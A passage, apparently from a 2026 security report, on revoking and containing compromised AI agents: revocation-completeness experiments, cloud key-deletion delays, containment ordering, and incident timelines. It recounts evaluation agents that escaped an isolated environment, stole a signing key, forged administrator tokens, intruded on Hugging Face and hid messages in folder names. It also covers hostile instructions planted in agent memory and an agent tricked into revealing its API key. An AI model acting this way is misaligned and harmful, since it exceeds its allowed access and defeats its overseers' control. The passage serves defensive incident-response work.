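*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) says the design can revoke whole hierarchies if its assumptions about timing and keys hold, but those assumptions exclude some of the most important compromises.

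The 40 seconds start only after someone notices a problem and stops the parent, so they cover just the last two parts of the exposure window. If hostile text steers the refund agent for 25 minutes, the agent will sign heartbeats throughout and every service will accept its children.

If a thief has the parent's heartbeat key, stopping the parent doesn't help, because the thief can sign new heartbeats indefinitely. Deochake acknowledges that the operator then needs ordinary revocation, with a message telling each service to reject the key. The proposed protection is to keep the heartbeat key in secure hardware. But the heartbeat key is derived from the parent's main key, so a thief with the main key can compute it, and the hardware would have to protect both.

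Stopping a single child is also less certain than the paper suggests. Deochake's method is to stop sending heartbeats to that child, but all the children of one parent receive the same heartbeat, which contains nothing specific to any of them. A thief who has stolen the parcel checker's key can therefore use a heartbeat copied from one of its siblings. To be sure of stopping the parcel checker, the shop would have to revoke its credential separately or stop the whole group.

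The way the design creates keys also weakens its records. The refund agent can compute the parcel checker's private key, so an auditor can't tell which of the two made a signature, as with a shared key. A thief with the refund agent's main key could impersonate all its child agents. The parcel checker's signature also covers only the challenge and the heartbeat, not the request, so it isn't evidence of which record the parcel checker asked for.

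The shop could fix the attribution problem by letting each child create its own key pair and having the issuer certify the public key. The heartbeat checks would still work, because the binding uses the child's identifier, not its key.

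## Measured delays between revocation and enforcement

In the example of the stolen one-hour token, the payments service stopped accepting the token at 14:41. The shop could calculate that time only because the example fixed every delay in advance. In a real emergency, the shop needs evidence that every gateway has stopped accepting the agent, and the first confirmations to arrive don't provide it.

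In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues define the evidence needed to show that a revocation is complete, then measure what can happen when an operator accepts weaker evidence. Tests of Google, Amazon and Microsoft services show how long revocations take when the systems are working normally.

### Six stages of a revocation

Suppose the shop's login service sends revocation events to two receivers, and each receiver passes them on to four gateways. Liu and colleagues divide the process into six stages:

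| Stage | What has happened | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Nobody else knows about it |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed event | The event may not arrive |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event | The receiver may not have stored it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked the signature and stored the event | The gateways may still accept the agent |
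| C4 | Every gateway has saved an instruction to refuse the agent and sent a receipt | A call may have got through before the instruction arrived |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect through any gateway during a set period | A gateway missing from the list may still accept the agent, or a later call may succeed |

For a set of gateways *G* and an observation period *W*, the revocation is complete if:

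C0 and, for every gateway *g* in *G*, C4(*g*) and C5(*g*, *W*)

The formula omits the middle stages. They indicate progress, but a gateway could receive notice of the revocation by another route, or fail to receive it even after all three stages had succeeded.

Evidence that ends at C3 can't show whether every gateway enforces the revocation. In one case, both receivers store the event, all eight gateways start refusing the agent, and every later call fails. In another, both receivers store the event, but one of them can't reach a gateway, and that gateway allows a refund. The records from C0 to C3 are identical in the two cases. As in Zhao's proof about missing receipts, no method that reads only those records can tell the cases apart.

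The proof has an exception for systems with stronger guarantees about timing or about refusing by default. With Deochake's heartbeats or short-lived tokens, for example, the operator can wait for the time limit to expire without checking whether any message arrived. The operator then relies on every service to enforce that limit, which also needs testing.

### One broken link among 16 machines

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiment on 16 machines rented from Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways, spread over three data-centre zones. The other eight ran Keycloak (open-source login software) and its database, the two receivers, two services that the calls could affect, a program that sent the calls, and a controller that introduced the fault.

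Each test block had three phases. In each phase, the researchers logged a user out through Keycloak, which sent a signed event to both receivers. They then sent 225 calls through the gateways. Each successful call created a file or a database row. The researchers counted these by inspecting the files and the database directly rather than relying on the gateways' replies.

In the normal phase, the event reached every gateway. In the fault phase, a firewall rule stopped the second receiver from contacting its four gateways but left all other traffic alone. The last phase removed the rule. The normal and fault phases swapped places in every other block, so their order couldn't explain the result. These are the totals for 30 blocks:

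| Phase | Calls sent | Calls allowed | Effects | Second receiver's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6,750 | 0 | 0 | Event stored, four gateway receipts |
| Fault | 6,750 | 3,360 | 3,360 | Event stored, no gateway receipts |
| Link restored | 6,750 | 0 | 0 | Event stored, four gateway receipts |

In every fault phase, the second receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of the 225 calls still took effect, all through that receiver's four gateways. The other two phases rule out simpler explanations, such as that the gateways never enforced revocations or that the fault permanently damaged them. When the researchers rebuilt the whole system on separate machines, they got the same totals.

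The failure rate of 49.78% came from the experiment's design. The second receiver served half the gateways, and the researchers had assigned 112 of the 225 calls to those gateways before the experiment began. If it had served two gateways instead of four, the rate would have been about a quarter. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often production systems fail. For the same reason, the 60 blocks in the two runs aren't 60 independent samples. The experiment shows what follows from this fault, but finding out how common the fault is would require a different study.

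Keycloak had no reason to resend the event, because the receiver had acknowledged it. A second delivery route doesn't necessarily help either. Polling would not have recovered the event stuck behind the firewall rule, because an acknowledged event is no longer waiting for collection. Polling did work in a separate test, where the receiver collected the revocation from Keycloak and passed it on correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest triggering a repair when gateway receipts are missing, keeping the event pending until the receipts arrive, or giving gateways another source they can read directly.

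### An agent that reacts to refusals

The 225 calls were fixed in advance, whereas a real agent may retry, change tools or give up after a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran a live agent from MCPMark, a benchmark for agents that use MCP tools. The agent used GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, and attempted ten tasks on files and databases. The researchers revoked its access after its first tool call finished but before it saw the result.

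| | Normal delivery | Fault after the receiver stored the event |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with at least one later call | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31, all denied | 344, all allowed |
| Effects | 0 | 145, in 16 runs |

The difference between 31 and 344 calls comes partly from the agent's behaviour. It usually stopped soon after a refusal, at about two calls per run, but made about 19 when its calls kept working. Because the agent followed different paths in the two conditions, the ratio of the totals doesn't measure relative harm. The agent also performed poorly, and only four of the study's 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation, passed the benchmark's check of the finished task. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can keep changing data after a revocation that looks delivered, but weak evidence of how much a more capable agent would change.

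### Receipts alone are not enough

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that applies their definition. The operator first registers the gateways, the calls to watch and the observation period, which are then fixed. The monitor collects gateway receipts and separate records of effects, and returns one of four verdicts: complete within those bounds, partly enforced, not enough evidence, or violated. If a forbidden refund goes through at 14:38 and the gateway's receipt arrives at 14:40, the verdict stays "violated".

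They compared three rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation:

| Rule for declaring the revocation complete | Cases wrongly declared complete |
|---|---|
| The receiver has stored the event | 7 |
| Every gateway has sent a receipt | 5 |
| Every gateway has sent a receipt, and the full observation period shows no effects | 0 |

The perfect score was predictable, since the researchers wrote the cases and the expected answers to match their definition. The middle row is more useful because it shows that waiting for receipts from every gateway still gave the wrong answer in five cases. Forbidden calls had got through in three of them, the observation period was still open in one, and evidence about effects was missing in the other.

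The monitor trusts the records it receives, so an attacker who controls a gateway could send a receipt and still let the agent's calls through. Evidence from the payments service would expose this if it covered those calls, which is a good reason to collect it from somewhere the gateway's operator can't alter.

### Two hypotheses that failed

Liu and colleagues also report two results that went against them. They had hoped that pushing revocations to gateways and adding an independent repair route would work at a reasonable cost. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, they compared ten methods, with limits set in advance on missed revocations, calls wrongly allowed or refused, audit evidence and network traffic. The comparison with polling a revocation log shows the problem:

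| Share of deliveries suppressed | Method | Calls wrongly allowed per gateway | Messages per gateway (limit 8.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push with repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Log polling | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Push with repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Log polling | 50.5 | 6.0 |

Push with repair was far better at stopping calls, but it exceeded the traffic limit when half the deliveries failed. An operator might reasonably choose it anyway and accept one and a half extra messages for better protection against stolen credentials.

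Heartbeats failed the same comparison, even with 20% suppression. They used 12 messages per gateway and produced neither an explicit revocation event nor audit evidence. The heartbeat design never sends a revocation event, so it could not meet that criterion. All ten methods were simplified models, not working products.

The other hypothesis was that a risk-based schedule would reduce harm by at least 30% compared with treating everything alike. Across 204 benchmark runs, the schedule missed that target on both measures, and estimated harm was slightly higher than with uniform treatment.

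### Deleted Google API keys

Large cloud services copy each change to many servers, and some servers get it later than others. Engineers call this eventual consistency. A revoked credential can therefore keep working for a while even without a fault like the one in the experiment.

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) measured the delay on behalf of the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials over two days, he created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The shortest delay was nearly 8 minutes, the median about 16 and the longest nearly 23. Leon limited his request rate out of consideration for Google's systems, and says a faster test might have found a longer delay.

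Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. In five further trials, Leon sent requests from three regions at once. Over the whole delay, about 49% of requests from the United States and from Europe succeeded, compared with 22% from Asia. A thief in the United States making two calls a second could try 1,920 in 16 minutes, and at a 49% success rate more than 900 would work.

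Keys for Google's Gemini models, maps and database services all behaved this way. Newer Gemini keys, however, stopped working after about a minute, and service account keys, which programs use to identify themselves, stopped after about five seconds. Google can evidently revoke credentials quickly at its scale. The longer delay is a particular problem for a company that creates a new key for each agent task and deletes it at the end, because each key may keep working for 23 minutes after its task ends.

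When users delete a key, Google tells them the key can no longer make requests. Google first closed Leon's report, saying it would not fix the problem, but by 22 May 2026 had reopened it as a top-priority bug. It does not appear to have announced a fix since. Leon advises assuming that deletion takes 30 minutes and watching the key's traffic during that time.

That traffic becomes harder to interpret as the deletion spreads, because Google's usage graph labels rejected requests `apikey:UNKNOWN` and groups all deleted keys together. The graph doesn't show whether a rejected request came from the thief or from an old program still using an unrelated deleted key.

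### Delays at other cloud services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) enforces changes much sooner. Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* describes research by the security company OFFENSAI that found a delay of about four seconds between a change to an AWS identity and its enforcement. But the change appears in the administrative records at once, so an intruder with administrative rights may see it and undo it before it takes effect.

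AWS has fixed one case, in which someone could use deleted access keys to create new ones, but Agavriloae reports that the other delays remained. He recommends blocking the compromised identity with an organisation-level policy, which the intruder can't change, before deleting its keys and ending its sessions. In *Troubleshoot IAM*, AWS tells customers to expect delays and to verify that a change has propagated before anything important depends on it.

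Kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, a set of small trials from February 2026, got an AWS result consistent with OFFENSAI's and added figures for Google and Microsoft. Google's own estimates, in Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, are for changes to permissions, not for deleted keys. Together, the figures range from seconds to hours:

| Change | Delay before enforcement | Source |
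|---|---|---|
| Change an AWS identity | About 4 seconds | Agavriloae |
| Delete a Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Leon |
| Disable a Google service account | About 5 seconds | Kabinet |
| Disable a Microsoft Entra user | About 9 to 14 seconds | Kabinet |
| Delete a newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | Leon |
| Change a Google Cloud access policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or more | Google Cloud |
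| Delete an ordinary Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes | Leon |
| Change who belongs to a Google group | Typically several minutes, possibly hours or more | Google Cloud |

These delays aren't directly comparable, and some rest on one or two trials, but they can still help a responder choose between methods. If the refund agent gets its access through a Google group, removing it from the group may be the slowest way to stop it. Google Cloud notes that removing a member generally takes longer than adding one. A policy that denies the agent access directly should work sooner.

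Most exposed credentials have not been revoked. IT Pro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* (2026) reports that Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys and found that 88% still worked. Among 7,590 active users with leaked keys, 929 already had a restriction that AWS applies when it detects a leak. Of these, 112 had a version that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had left the keys in place for about three years after AWS's warning.

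### How to test a revocation

The practical test is to try the revoked credential at every gateway and watch for effects. For the refund agent, the shop could do this as follows:

1. List every gateway and service that accepts the agent's credential. The test can't cover a gateway that nobody remembered.
2. Choose a harmless call with a visible result, such as a one-cent refund to the shop's own test account. In a rehearsal, confirm that it works before the revocation. Otherwise, a later refusal might only mean that the test was broken.
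3. Revoke the credential and note the time.
4. Send the call to each gateway repeatedly, from more than one region if the service has several.
5. Check the payments service's own records for the refund, whatever the gateway replied.
6. Continue for at least the longest delay known for that kind of credential. If any call succeeds, keep testing, and treat the revocation as incomplete.

A single refused call is very weak evidence. Suppose 5% of requests still succeed, as they did one minute after deletion in one of Leon's trials. If each request has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* test calls all fail is:

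(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If requests were independent and *p* were 0.05, one test would miss the problem 95% of the time, 20 tests would miss it 36% of the time and 90 tests about 1% of the time. Real requests aren't independent, because calls from one place may keep reaching the same servers, so step 4 involves testing from several regions and testing each gateway separately.

The test also has to cover each kind of action that matters. AWS can refuse one operation and still allow another for a key under the leak restriction, so a failed refund would not show that the agent had lost access to customer records.

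After a real theft, the shop may not have the stolen token or its matching private key to test with. It can still test another credential that it revoked in the same way at the same time, though this won't show whether it misidentified the stolen one. The test calls will appear beside the thief's in the logs, so the shop should record when it sent them and from which addresses.

Regular rehearsals with a spare agent avoid most of these difficulties and give the shop its own figures before it needs them. The shop should plan around the longest delay it measures. Leon's median delay was 16 minutes, and a responder who relied on that would have declared some keys unusable up to seven minutes before they stopped working.

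## Stopping a compromised agent and everything it left behind

Even when every gateway enforces a revocation, it ends only the access that came with that credential. Suppose an intruder controls the refund agent's host for three hours on a Saturday. On Sunday the shop revokes the agent's token and confirms that every service refuses it. Depending on what he did on Saturday, the intruder may still have other ways to get money out:

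| What the intruder left or took | Why it survives revocation | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A new administrator account at the payments service | It has its own password | Deleting the account and ending its sessions |
| His own SSH key on the host | The host accepts logins without the agent's token | Removing the key or rebuilding the host |
| A program that starts a new sub-agent every night | It can ask the login service for a new token | Stopping it and rebuilding the host |
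| A copy of the login service's signing key | He can make new tokens himself | Replacing the key |
| An instruction in the agent's memory file to refund one company without a complaint number | The replacement agent reads it and acts with its own valid token | Restoring the memory from before Saturday |

Containment has to deal with all of these, and the order matters.

### The order of the steps

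For the shop, a workable sequence would be:

1. Preserve evidence. Cut the host off from the network, pause the agent, and copy the host's memory, disk and logs to a machine that the host can't reach.
2. Stop the agent and its sub-agents, including those on other machines, and cancel their queued jobs and scheduled restarts.
3. Block new credentials. The login service should refuse renewals, token exchanges and registrations from the agent and its host.
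4. Replace every signing key that the intruder could have copied.
5. Revoke the credentials that the agent already had, any it obtained in exchange for them, and any others stored on the host.
6. Remove the accounts, login keys and software that the agent created.
7. Clear hostile text from the agent's memory and from files that other agents read.
8. Warn other organisations whose systems or credentials the agent reached.

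Copying the evidence comes first because each later step destroys some of it. Ending a process erases its working memory, which may hold the only list of the sub-agents it started, and deleting an account can delete its history. Cutting off the host's network access takes seconds and prevents most further harm from that host during the copying. It doesn't stop a thief who has already copied the token to another computer, so if money is still leaving, the payments service should refuse the agent's refunds immediately.

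If the shop revoked tokens before it blocked renewals, the agent could get a new token while responders were still revoking the old ones. Replacing the signing key early likewise prevents anyone from using the old key to forge new valid tokens during that work. It also cancels every token signed with the old key, so responders have fewer to revoke one by one.

Some tasks should be done early. At step 3, the shop should deal with any account that can create credentials or restart the agent, since the intruder could use it to undo the rest of the work. The shop should also warn another organisation as soon as it finds that organisation's credentials, because the thief may already be using them.

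Emergency guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends an independent shutdown mechanism for the riskiest agents and a response team with an executive owner. The mechanism should be independent because agents may be able to disable a stop command that runs on a system they can reach. The team needs an executive owner so that someone has the authority to switch off a service such as refunds, even on a weekend.

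### Two attempts at containment in July 2026

In mid-2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in an isolated environment, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to that server on 26 June and created two administrator accounts. An alert the next day led responders to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

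On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet by another route.

Over the next few days, agents looking for answers to their test tasks broke into Hugging Face. On 13 July, agents also stole the key that the package server used to sign administrator tokens, and forged a token that the server accepted. OpenAI did not notice. On 19 July, agents from a different model found the key material, along with code for forging tokens, in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read without logging in. They used it to regain administrator access.

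An alert that day started the second response, which went much further:

| Step | From 5 July | From 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Kept the server's storage | Kept files that agents had put in an outside storage account |
| Stop the agents | Took the server offline, then resumed evaluations two days later | Stopped the evaluation and blocked it from running again |
| Block new credentials | Removed the agents' shared login and blocked the flawed way of getting tokens | Cut off the package server and later removed it from the environment |
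| Remove accounts and software | Rebuilt the server | Removed 22 administrator accounts and began rebuilding the whole cluster |
| Clear shared notes | Deleted the agents' messages | Disabled 311 repositories that agents used for messages |
| Warn others | Told the server software's developer about the flaw | Contacted Hugging Face |

The first response dealt with the server and the credentials, but agents were soon working on the same kind of task again. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises OpenAI's conference talk, lists the deletion of the messages and notes that the agents' new message channel required no login. Revoking credentials therefore could not have closed that channel.

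Deleting the messages also didn't remove whatever the models had learned from them. The research model behind most of the intrusion had trained while earlier agents were exchanging notes and reaching the internet through the package server. OpenAI found that its agents had learned during training to use improvised channels, which probably made them more likely to do so again. Replacing the credential and emptying the server didn't change the model's training, so OpenAI eventually had to withdraw the model.

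Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the evaluation. OpenAI reported that all workloads from that model family were shut down by 23 July, and it stopped the research model's training and other use on 25 July. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described the model as deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. Yet responders found another saved version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. A company that relies on stopping an agent therefore needs a list of every running copy and version.

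### Stolen issuer keys

Even if the shop revokes 10,000 tokens, a thief with the issuer's signing key can sign a new one, and any service that relies on the signature will accept it.

In OpenAI's case, the key that agents stole on 13 July still worked on 19 July. The agents could make fresh administrator tokens, so they didn't have to keep a program running on the server in the meantime. A search for hostile software could therefore have found nothing while they still had access.

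According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, agents found a signing key at Hugging Face too and used it to make their own short-lived tokens. When one expired, they could make another.

The remedy is to replace the key and make every service stop trusting the old one. Services normally keep a list of the issuer's current public keys. In a planned change, the issuer adds the new public key to the list and waits for services to fetch it before signing with the new private key. It removes the old public key once the last token signed with the old key has expired, so uncompromised agents keep working without interruption.

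After a theft, that wait would help the thief. Suppose the shop has 1,000 agents with one-hour tokens, and services fetch the list every ten minutes:

| | Planned change | Emergency change |
|---|---|---|
| Old public key | Stays on the list for 70 minutes | Comes off the list at once |
| How long a service might accept forged tokens | Up to 80 minutes | Up to 10 minutes |
| Honest tokens | All run to their normal expiry | All fail |
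| Renewals | About 17 a minute, as usual | 1,000 at nearly the same time |

The shop can shorten the ten minutes by telling each service directly to drop the old key. It should check that each one has, because a forged token may not expire for years.

The emergency change also breaks signed delegation chains that begin with a grant signed with the old key, so the parcel checker loses access even if neither it nor the agent that started it was compromised. Some agents will lose their tokens halfway through a task, for example after paying a refund but before updating the order. They will need the idempotency keys described earlier to resume without paying twice. If the old key also signed refresh tokens, Helen Marsh and her colleagues may have to log in again before their agents can work.

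The login service can reduce the rush by renewing the most important agents first. Giving each group of agents its own signing key would reduce the damage further. With four equal groups, a stolen key would interrupt 250 agents instead of 1,000, provided the thief couldn't reach the other three keys and each service accepted only the key for the group it served.

If the intruder still controls the login service, he can copy the new key as soon as the shop installs it. The shop has to move the service to a clean machine or remove the intruder before installing the new key, and the payments service should refuse all refunds in the meantime.

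Replacing the signing key won't cancel everything a thief obtained with a forged token. The thief may have used the token to create an ordinary account, download an API key or get a token from another issuer, and none of these depends on the old key. On 19 July, agents with access to OpenAI's infrastructure read 956 secrets from a central store, including other keys for the package server and credentials for the security monitoring tool. Each reusable secret had to be replaced separately.

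The shop should keep its record of the old public key because auditors need it to check tokens from before the theft. They will also need outside evidence of when those tokens existed.

### Accounts, login keys and software

Responders often start with the credential they know the attacker used, but attackers can add others within minutes. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* reports one case, observed by Microsoft, in which attackers added credentials to an application and then gave it the role of global administrator. If the victim replaced only the secret that first let the attackers in, the added credentials would still work and would give them control over accounts across the whole organisation.

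To find such additions, the shop should list every account, login key, permission, scheduled job and installed program that appeared or changed after the earliest possible time of the compromise. It can then match each one to a request from a real person. The refund agent's records aren't enough, because an intruder on the host could have left entries out. The payments and login services should have their own lists of accounts.

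Removing what an attacker built can fail just as badly if nobody replaces the credentials the attacker used. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* describes an attack in May 2026 in which someone used credentials stolen from Microsoft to publish malicious software packages. The packages soon came down, but Microsoft seems not to have replaced the credentials, and the same attacker apparently used them again to compromise 73 code repositories.

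When responders can't be sure they have found everything, rebuilding is safer than cleaning. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images (stored copies of a system in a known good state). According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, the agents had scattered code from their test exercises across the systems. Responders struggled to tell this code from real attack code, so they rebuilt wherever they had any doubt.

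A rebuild can still reintroduce the compromise if it restores the wrong data. The image has to date from before the compromise, and someone must check any stored files before copying them over. The key material that agents found on 19 July was in the package server's cache. If a new server had reused that cache, agents could have found the material there again, and it would still have worked if the server had kept its old signing key.

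### Memory and shared files

Many agents keep notes between tasks. If the refund agent's notes contain a hostile instruction, a replacement agent will read it when it starts. The replacement's credentials will be new and valid, so nothing in the login service's records will look wrong.

The shop therefore has to deal with the agent's memory before it starts a replacement. It can restore a copy from before the agent first read the hostile text, but this loses everything useful the agent has learned since. If nobody knows when that was, an empty memory is safer. If the shop asks another AI agent to find the bad notes, they could steer that agent too, unless it has no tools or credentials.

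Shared files spread the problem to agents the intruder never touched. OpenAI's agents used the package server to exchange credentials, commands and results, and agents in later evaluations could pick these up. After OpenAI rebuilt the server, agents put messages in folder names instead of inside files, so responders who searched only file contents would have missed them.

Notes and settings may also contain live credentials. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of one settings file from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a developer permanently approves a command, the program saves the whole command in that file, including any password in it. Apiiro also found secrets in agents' memory files, chat transcripts and handoff notes. Common scanning tools look for the distinctive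 formats of API keys, so they often miss such passwords.

Deleting these files isn't enough, since someone may already have copied them. Before clearing the agent's files, the shop should list the credentials it finds in them and replace them all. Otherwise, it won't know which ones to replace.

### Asking another organisation to revoke

A compromised agent may hold credentials that its operator can't revoke. OpenAI's agents found 14 access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset, and later took credentials from Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI had issued none of these credentials. The standard revocation request would not have helped, because an issuer accepts it only from the program it issued the token to.

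On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the outside storage account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion by an unknown attacker. Hugging Face also recognised the storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server from its investigation. The request helped the two companies work out that they were investigating the same incident.

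Three days earlier, on 17 July, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. The preserved files linked the intrusion to those agents, which is a practical reason to copy evidence before deleting anything.

Hugging Face began replacing credentials before it knew who the attacker was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and begun a wider replacement of other secrets as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. The precaution was reasonable because the agents had obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and messaging system, as well as dozens of API keys for outside services. Replacing a secret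 would also often be quicker than proving that nobody had read it.

Hugging Face could replace its own users' tokens, but each of those outside API keys required a change at the company that issued it. If one of those companies had then found signs of misuse, it might have had to warn others.

A company that asks an issuer to revoke credentials should avoid putting a live credential in an email. For a long random token, it can send the token's identifier or a hash, which the issuer can compare with its records. Guessing such a token from its hash is not practical, although guessing can work for hashed values with few possibilities, such as refund amounts. The company should also ask the issuer to confirm which credentials it has revoked and when services stopped accepting them.

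Customers may be able to act without waiting for the vendor. In October 2026, Microsoft reported that a hacking group it calls Storm-0940 had used stolen credentials from a ConnectWise backup product to try to enter the Microsoft 365 accounts of ConnectWise's customers. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* explains that the product already had permission to access those accounts. ConnectWise could replace the credentials for everyone, while each customer could withdraw the permission it had given, though this would also stop its backups. On 25 October, ConnectWise was still testing its repairs before letting business partners back in.

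### Attacks that take minutes

ARTEX is an open-source program that directs AI agents through security tests. In November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) disclosed that attackers had used it to search GitHub for application secrets, then used them to act inside the victims' systems. In one case, an agent found a leaked secret, signed in as the application and began taking data from a store of keys and passwords five minutes after its search began. It corrected some failed requests in about 28 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026).

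Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five-minute figure comes from a single case and is not an average. Accounts differ on whether the agent was using ARTEX. Help Net Security says it belonged to an ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributes the case only to agentic software in general.

These intervals from 2026 show where the time goes:

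| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the start of the search to data access, in the case Microsoft disclosed | 5 minutes |
| From first targeting to privileged access, in an attack by Storm-0940 | Under 3 hours |
| From OpenAI's alert on 19 July until it began stopping the evaluation | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| From the theft of OpenAI's signing key to that alert | About 6 days |
| Use of a stolen AI model key belonging to METR | About 3 weeks |

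The second interval comes from Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), and the last comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

The theft from METR began in March, when an attacker found an agent dashboard that one of its researchers had put online. A flaw had silently turned off the login check. The attacker got an agent to reveal its API key, added an SSH key to the machine so he could return, and used model credits with a market value of about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

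METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed the theft. Its normal work uses models heavily and produces many odd errors, its dashboard didn't show all users the requests that had exceeded usage limits, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. It also had free credits, so there was no bill to alert anyone.

$600,000 over three weeks is about $1,200 an hour, so having revocation take effect in 40 seconds instead of an hour would have saved about 0.2% of the total, while spotting the theft on the first day would have saved roughly 95%. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. These will work better if each experiment has its own key, because people can then compare each key's use with what the experiment should need.

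Once METR identified the source, it revoked all the researcher's access, stopped and copied the machine, replaced every credential on it, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. It then alerted the AI company. METR cut off access before copying the evidence. This departs from the usual order, but it is sensible when the attacker is still spending money. If METR had replaced only the stolen API key, the attacker could have used the SSH key to look for the new API key.

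An organisation can fix a known leak quickly. The UK's Planning Inspectorate left a login credential in public code for 18 months, then fixed the problem within 20 minutes of a researcher's report, according to ITPro's *Researchers 'god-tier' flaws and leaked credentials in UK government's open source codebases*. The agency said its own monitoring had already detected the researcher's test. Even 20 minutes would have been too slow for the attack that Microsoft disclosed. By then the agent could have copied other secrets from the store, and revoking the first secret would not have revoked the others.

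Deleting a leaked secret from the latest version of the code also doesn't help much, because the secret can remain in the repository's history. The security company GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a test repository, some only in its history. In every run where an ARTEX agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a key that the researchers had removed in the next change. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test measured only discovery. Microsoft advises replacing a published credential immediately, updating the applications that use it and removing the published copy. Each of those applications may stop working until someone updates it, which is another reason not to share a credential among many agents.

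To speed up its decisions, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown for when nobody responds. Pausing within an hour would be much faster than the response of 19 July, but an attack like the one Microsoft disclosed would be over long before then.

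For attacks that fast, a program has to respond first. The shop's gateway could suspend the refund agent after, say, ten refunds in five minutes, then call a person. At $200 each, that would limit the loss through the gateway to $2,000. Suspension is easier to reverse than revocation, so a false alarm would only delay some refunds. But an attacker could trigger the limit on purpose to stop the shop's work, or keep stealing just below the limit if they knew what it was.

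## Reconstructing what a compromised agent did

Once the shop has contained its refund agent, it still has to find out what happened during the three hours on Saturday when an intruder controlled the host. Until it knows, it can't recover all the money, warn the right customers or decide which records to keep using. This can be hard even with plenty of evidence. Hugging Face, OpenAI and several outside groups investigated the July 2026 intrusion using different records, and they still disagree on some points.

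### What an investigator must establish

For the shop, five questions matter, and different records answer them:

| Question | Best record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Receipts, compared with the payments and shipping services' own lists of calls | Some services may keep no list |
| In what order? | Positions in a log, and outside timestamps where several logs are involved | Signers can choose their own times |
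| Which agent acted, and on whose authority? | The credential in each request, and the login service's record of the grants behind it | A shared or stolen credential can point to the wrong party |
| What effects did the actions have? | The payments ledger, the order database and the mail server | Later changes may hide earlier ones |
| When did the shop lose control? | Login histories, the copy of the host's disk, and records kept outside the host | The earliest sign that anyone finds may not be the first |

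Suppose a receipt from 15:10 on Saturday records that the agent looked up an order, while the payments service lists a $180 refund under the agent's token in the same minute. The payments record is better evidence, because the intruder controlled the machine that made the receipt but not the one that issued the refund. The login service can show which grant the token came from. None of these records shows whether the model or the intruder sent the request, since both could use the same token from the same machine.

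The time of the compromise affects every other answer, because anything the host recorded afterwards may be false. It also differs for each thing the investigator wants to rely on. For the July case, the timeline that OpenAI published gives these times:

| What an investigator might rely on | Unsafe from, at the latest (UTC) | What happened then |
|---|---|---|
| Records on OpenAI's first package server | 20:15 on 26 June | Agents gained administrator access |
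| Access tokens of 14 Hugging Face users | 09:41 on 10 July | An agent found them in a public dataset and shared them |
| Credentials on Hugging Face's production servers | 04:38 on 11 July | A server first disclosed its settings to an agent |
| The rebuilt package server's signing key | 08:46 on 13 July | Agents stole the key |

Each of these could have become unsafe earlier. The users' tokens, for example, were already public, so someone else may have copied them before the agents did. Agents had been leaving each other messages on the first package server since 12 May, using a login OpenAI had given them. An investigator who looked only for stolen credentials would have missed those six weeks of messages.

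### Hugging Face's reconstruction

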